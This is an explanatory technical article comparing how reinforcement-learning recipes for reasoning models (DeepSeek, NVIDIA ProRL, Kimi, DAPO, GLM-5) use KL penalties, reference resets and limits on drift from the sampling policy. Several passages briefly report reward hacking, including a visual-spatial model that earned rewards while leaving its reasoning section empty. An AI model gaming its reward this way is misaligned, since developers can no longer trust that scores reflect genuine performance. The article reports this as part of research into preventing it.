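DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, with β = 0.001. Every 400 steps, it replaced the reference with the latest version of the learner. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so it used 26 references in turn. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1's first reinforcement-learning stage used the same β and replacement interval.

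DeepSeek says it resets the reference model because the policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and because resets balance room for exploration against stable training. It does not report a comparison run with a frozen reference.

The penalty can't have constrained the final model much. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.001, even a frozen reference would allow a response's probability to rise by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. If the penalty mattered, it probably did so by changing the path training took. The clipping rule was loose too, since it acted only when a token had become more than 11 times as likely as when the model sampled it.

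DeepSeek dealt with reward hacking in other ways. It used rules to check answers to reasoning problems, because it had found that learned reward models were easy to exploit in large-scale training. R1's second stage of reinforcement learning used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but corrects the gradient of the K3 estimate, which R1 had used in the loss. The correction multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the sampling policy's. For fresh samples, the corrected pull is the sum of the two incorrect pulls that K3 gives when placed in the reward and in the loss. In the earlier two-response example, these were +0.202 and −0.400, which sum to the correct value of −0.198.

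According to DeepSeek, the old gradient gave unlimited weight to tokens that had become much rarer under the learner than under the reference, which made updates noisy and training unstable. R1's resets may have helped partly by limiting this effect, though DeepSeek doesn't report testing this. V3.2 also varies the penalty's strength by subject, using little or none for mathematics.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) moves further from the older pattern. DeepSeek trained specialist models using GRPO with settings close to its earlier ones, then replaced the final mixed stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. The student minimises a weighted sum of its KL divergences from these teachers. This sum resembles a reference penalty, but minimising it moves the student towards skills it has yet to learn.

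DeepSeek also used older weights to stabilise V4's pretraining. The model contains many expert subnetworks and a router that chooses among them for each token. When the loss spiked, DeepSeek rolled training back slightly and temporarily used weights from several steps earlier to choose the experts and the current weights for everything else. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why this worked. Like a target network, the lagged copy serves to interrupt a feedback loop rather than to preserve behaviour.

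### ProRL's eight runs

ProRL, NVIDIA's recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, resets the reference model when a reset seems necessary. *Scaling Up RL* describes its use on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from R1's answers. The training set contained about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction-following, all with rewards that a program could check. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, which is about three weeks on 32 GPUs.

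NVIDIA found that under plain GRPO without a penalty, the model's entropy collapsed early, leaving too little variety among its answers for further learning. Adding a very weak penalty (β = 0.0001) reduced the problem, as did loosening the upper limit on clipping.

In long runs, NVIDIA observed that the KL term could grow to dominate the loss, which shrank the updates. This is surprising for such a small β. With K3 in the loss, the penalty on a sampled token matches an advantage of 1 (a response scoring one standard deviation above its group's average) only if the reference makes that token about 10,000 times as likely as the learner does. But each batch had 256 prompts with 16 responses each, so it probably contained millions of tokens, and a few of them could be that extreme. The penalty could also dominate because the reward signal weakened. NVIDIA responded with a hard reset of both the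 reference and the optimiser.

| Run | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Four kinds of task, about 8,000 tokens of context, 16 responses per prompt | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following | Answers suddenly grew longer as the model repeated itself without stopping |
| 4 and 5 | Penalised answers that didn't end properly | Answers became somewhat shorter, and progress levelled off |
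| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt, two hard resets | Scores and answer lengths rose |
| 8 | About 16,000 tokens of context, 16 responses per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

The team reset the reference model when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. Guo and colleagues do almost the reverse, refreshing a teacher only after the student has improved. Resetting after a decline is risky because it can copy a damaged model into the reference, and the penalty then keeps the policy close to that model.

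By the end, scores had risen by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction-following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The detailed results give slightly larger gains of 15.7 in mathematics, 25.9 in science and 22.0 in instruction-following. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of marker.

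These results show that a small model can keep improving through a long run with resets, but they don't show how much the resets contributed. Only the change from run 1 to run 2 kept the data, reward and sampling the same, but the optimiser changed along with the reference. The best evidence that a moving reference itself helps comes from controlled tests such as Ackermann and colleagues', in which resets beat a matching schedule for β.

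*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) resets the reference model at fixed intervals, which is meant to prevent any single large change in the learner. The reward favours short reasoning, and a learner that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Because the reference moves with the learner, it would do much less to prevent a gradual change with the same result.

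### A new reference for every batch

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, doesn't keep a separate reference model. For each response, the loss in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) is

(r − r̄ − τ × ln(π/π_old))²,

where r̄ is the average reward for responses to that prompt, π_old is the policy that generated them and τ is a positive constant. The loss is zero when

π = π_old × exp((r − r̄)/τ).

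Apart from the scaling, this is the exponential tilt that a KL penalty produces, with τ in place of β and the previous policy as the reference. The updated policy becomes π_old for the next batch. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the method as a reference reset built into the loss, and their guarantees for resets cover a simplified version of it.

This loss has no term for distance from the original model. Moonshot instead guards against forgetting by continuing to train on hand-picked examples during reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI did with pretraining text.

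The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) changes the rule to an ordinary policy gradient with a penalty of τ times the square of ln(π/π_old) on each token. Tokens whose log-ratio falls outside a set interval contribute no policy gradient. Moonshot found this cut-off essential for stability in long tasks that use tools.

The Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no separate, longer-lived reference policy, but the τ term in K2.5 still acts as a penalty, so Lambert's description of them as having no KL penalty and no reference policy is only partly right. For small changes, the term's gradient is close to that of a KL penalty of weight 2τ towards the policy that generated the batch.

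### Recipes without a penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models, removes the penalty. It argues that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction isn't needed. DAPO also gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, instead of using a learned reward.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, lists Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo among the other projects that left out the penalty. Open-Reasoner-Zero found in ablations that the penalty wasn't essential and limited how long answers grew. But Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported substantial improvements, so good results alone don't show which choice is better.

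NVIDIA suggests that the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to base models, and that a penalty still helps a model that already reasons well. An ablation by the Skywork-OR1 team counts against this. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter relative of NVIDIA's starting model with the penalty on, the divergence soon fell towards zero and AIME scores levelled off. NVIDIA might have avoided that problem by combining a tiny β with resets, so the two teams' results don't directly contradict each other.

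Removing the penalty can also harm training. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without it, and a β of 0.0001 towards a frozen reference was enough to prevent this. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch with a penalty towards the policy that had generated the data. Removing that penalty made errors increase during training when the reward came only at the end of a task.

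Lambert describes two more recent recipes. He reports that the recipe for the Chinese model GLM-5 dropped the penalty to speed up improvement. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work through a computer's command line, his team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose to use no penalty (β = 0).

A reference model can still help monitor training when there is no penalty for diverging from it. Lambert shows a run of the open model OLMo 2, trained from its base version with β = 0, in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the logged divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated. He considers this healthy and says a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model.

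### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Lambert's lecture describes how the purpose of regularisation changed. Training recipes for reasoning models often dropped the penalty so that the models would learn faster. Regularisation returned as training moved to agents that use tools over many turns, but it now limits how far the learner moves from the policy that generated its data.

That policy differs from the learner for several reasons. Developers usually generate a large batch of responses and then make several updates from it, so the later updates use responses from an outdated policy. Responses also come from fast inference software, which may give slightly different probabilities from the training software even with identical weights. And an agent may take so long over a task that the weights change before it finishes. In TMax, instability was absent in conversations with fewer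 than 5 assistant turns and grew once they passed 10.

Small differences in token probabilities matter because they multiply. If one program's probability for every token is 0.1% higher than the other's, its probability for a 10,000-token response is about 22,000 times higher. Random differences would partly cancel.

Three newer recipes discard unreliable gradients. *DeepSeek-V3.2* ignores a response that scored below average if the learner has already moved too far from it, because pushing the learner further away could destabilise training. K2.5 applies its cut-off to individual tokens, regardless of the response's score. GLM-5 uses a related method called IcePop.

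DPPO, another method from 2026, measures the difference in a token's probability instead of the ratio. It therefore treats a fall from 99% to 80% as a larger change than a rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. The rise makes the token ten times as likely but adds only 0.09 percentage points. The fall is 19 points, yet PPO's common limit of 20% would allow it because the ratio is 0.81.

As with repeated resets, limiting the change from each batch doesn't limit the total. Suppose a rule let a response's probability rise by at most 20% per batch. A response that started at one in a million could still pass 50% after 72 batches, and R1-Zero trained on 650. Regularisation has therefore returned as a way to protect stability, and it does little to keep the original model's behaviour.

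| Recipe | Policy that limits the learner | Main reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | Frozen fine-tuned model | Errors in the reward model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Copy replaced every 400 steps, β = 0.001 | Exploration and stability |
| ProRL | Copy replaced when progress fails, β = 0.0001 | Variety of answers, and updates that had shrunk |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | Policy that generated the batch | Stability |
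| DAPO | No reference penalty | Long reasoning requires large changes |
| GLM-5 | No reference penalty, IcePop limits drift from the sampling policy | Faster improvement |

### Whether the type of reward explains the pattern

According to Lambert, checkable rewards need less of a reference penalty because they are much less prone to overoptimisation than learned reward models. V3.2 fits this explanation well because its penalty is weakest in mathematics, although mathematics differs from other subjects in more than its reward. The cautious use of preference rewards in R1 also fits.

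The pattern has exceptions. Kimi K2 trains on creative writing and other open-ended tasks by having the model judge its own answers, with no frozen reference to constrain it. V4 also uses the learner as a judge and trains its judging along with its answers. Both companies use written rubrics for the reward, and Kimi adds rules against reward hacking. Kimi's judge also keeps learning from the latest checkable answers, which weakens the old argument for keeping the learner near the responses the reward model was first trained on. But when a model judges itself, the same mistake can affect both the answer and the score.

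Checkable rewards also have loopholes. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model sometimes earned the reward while leaving its reasoning section empty. When the team added a reward for length, some answers repeated the empty section's markers.

Other explanations fit the reports just as well. Reasoning models train for longer than older preference-trained models did, write longer answers, and have to change more, all of which make a frozen reference more restrictive. Keeping a reference also takes memory and computation. The recipes aren't independent either, since developers borrow from one another, as NVIDIA did from DAPO. A count of recipes with and without a penalty is therefore weak evidence about which works better, especially since companies mostly report runs that succeeded.

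OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these settings for their current models. The biggest gap is in training for safety and human preferences, where rewards are hardest to check and the case for a frozen reference is strongest. Outsiders can't tell whether these companies still use a frozen reference in that training, how strong the penalty is, or how often they replace the reference model.
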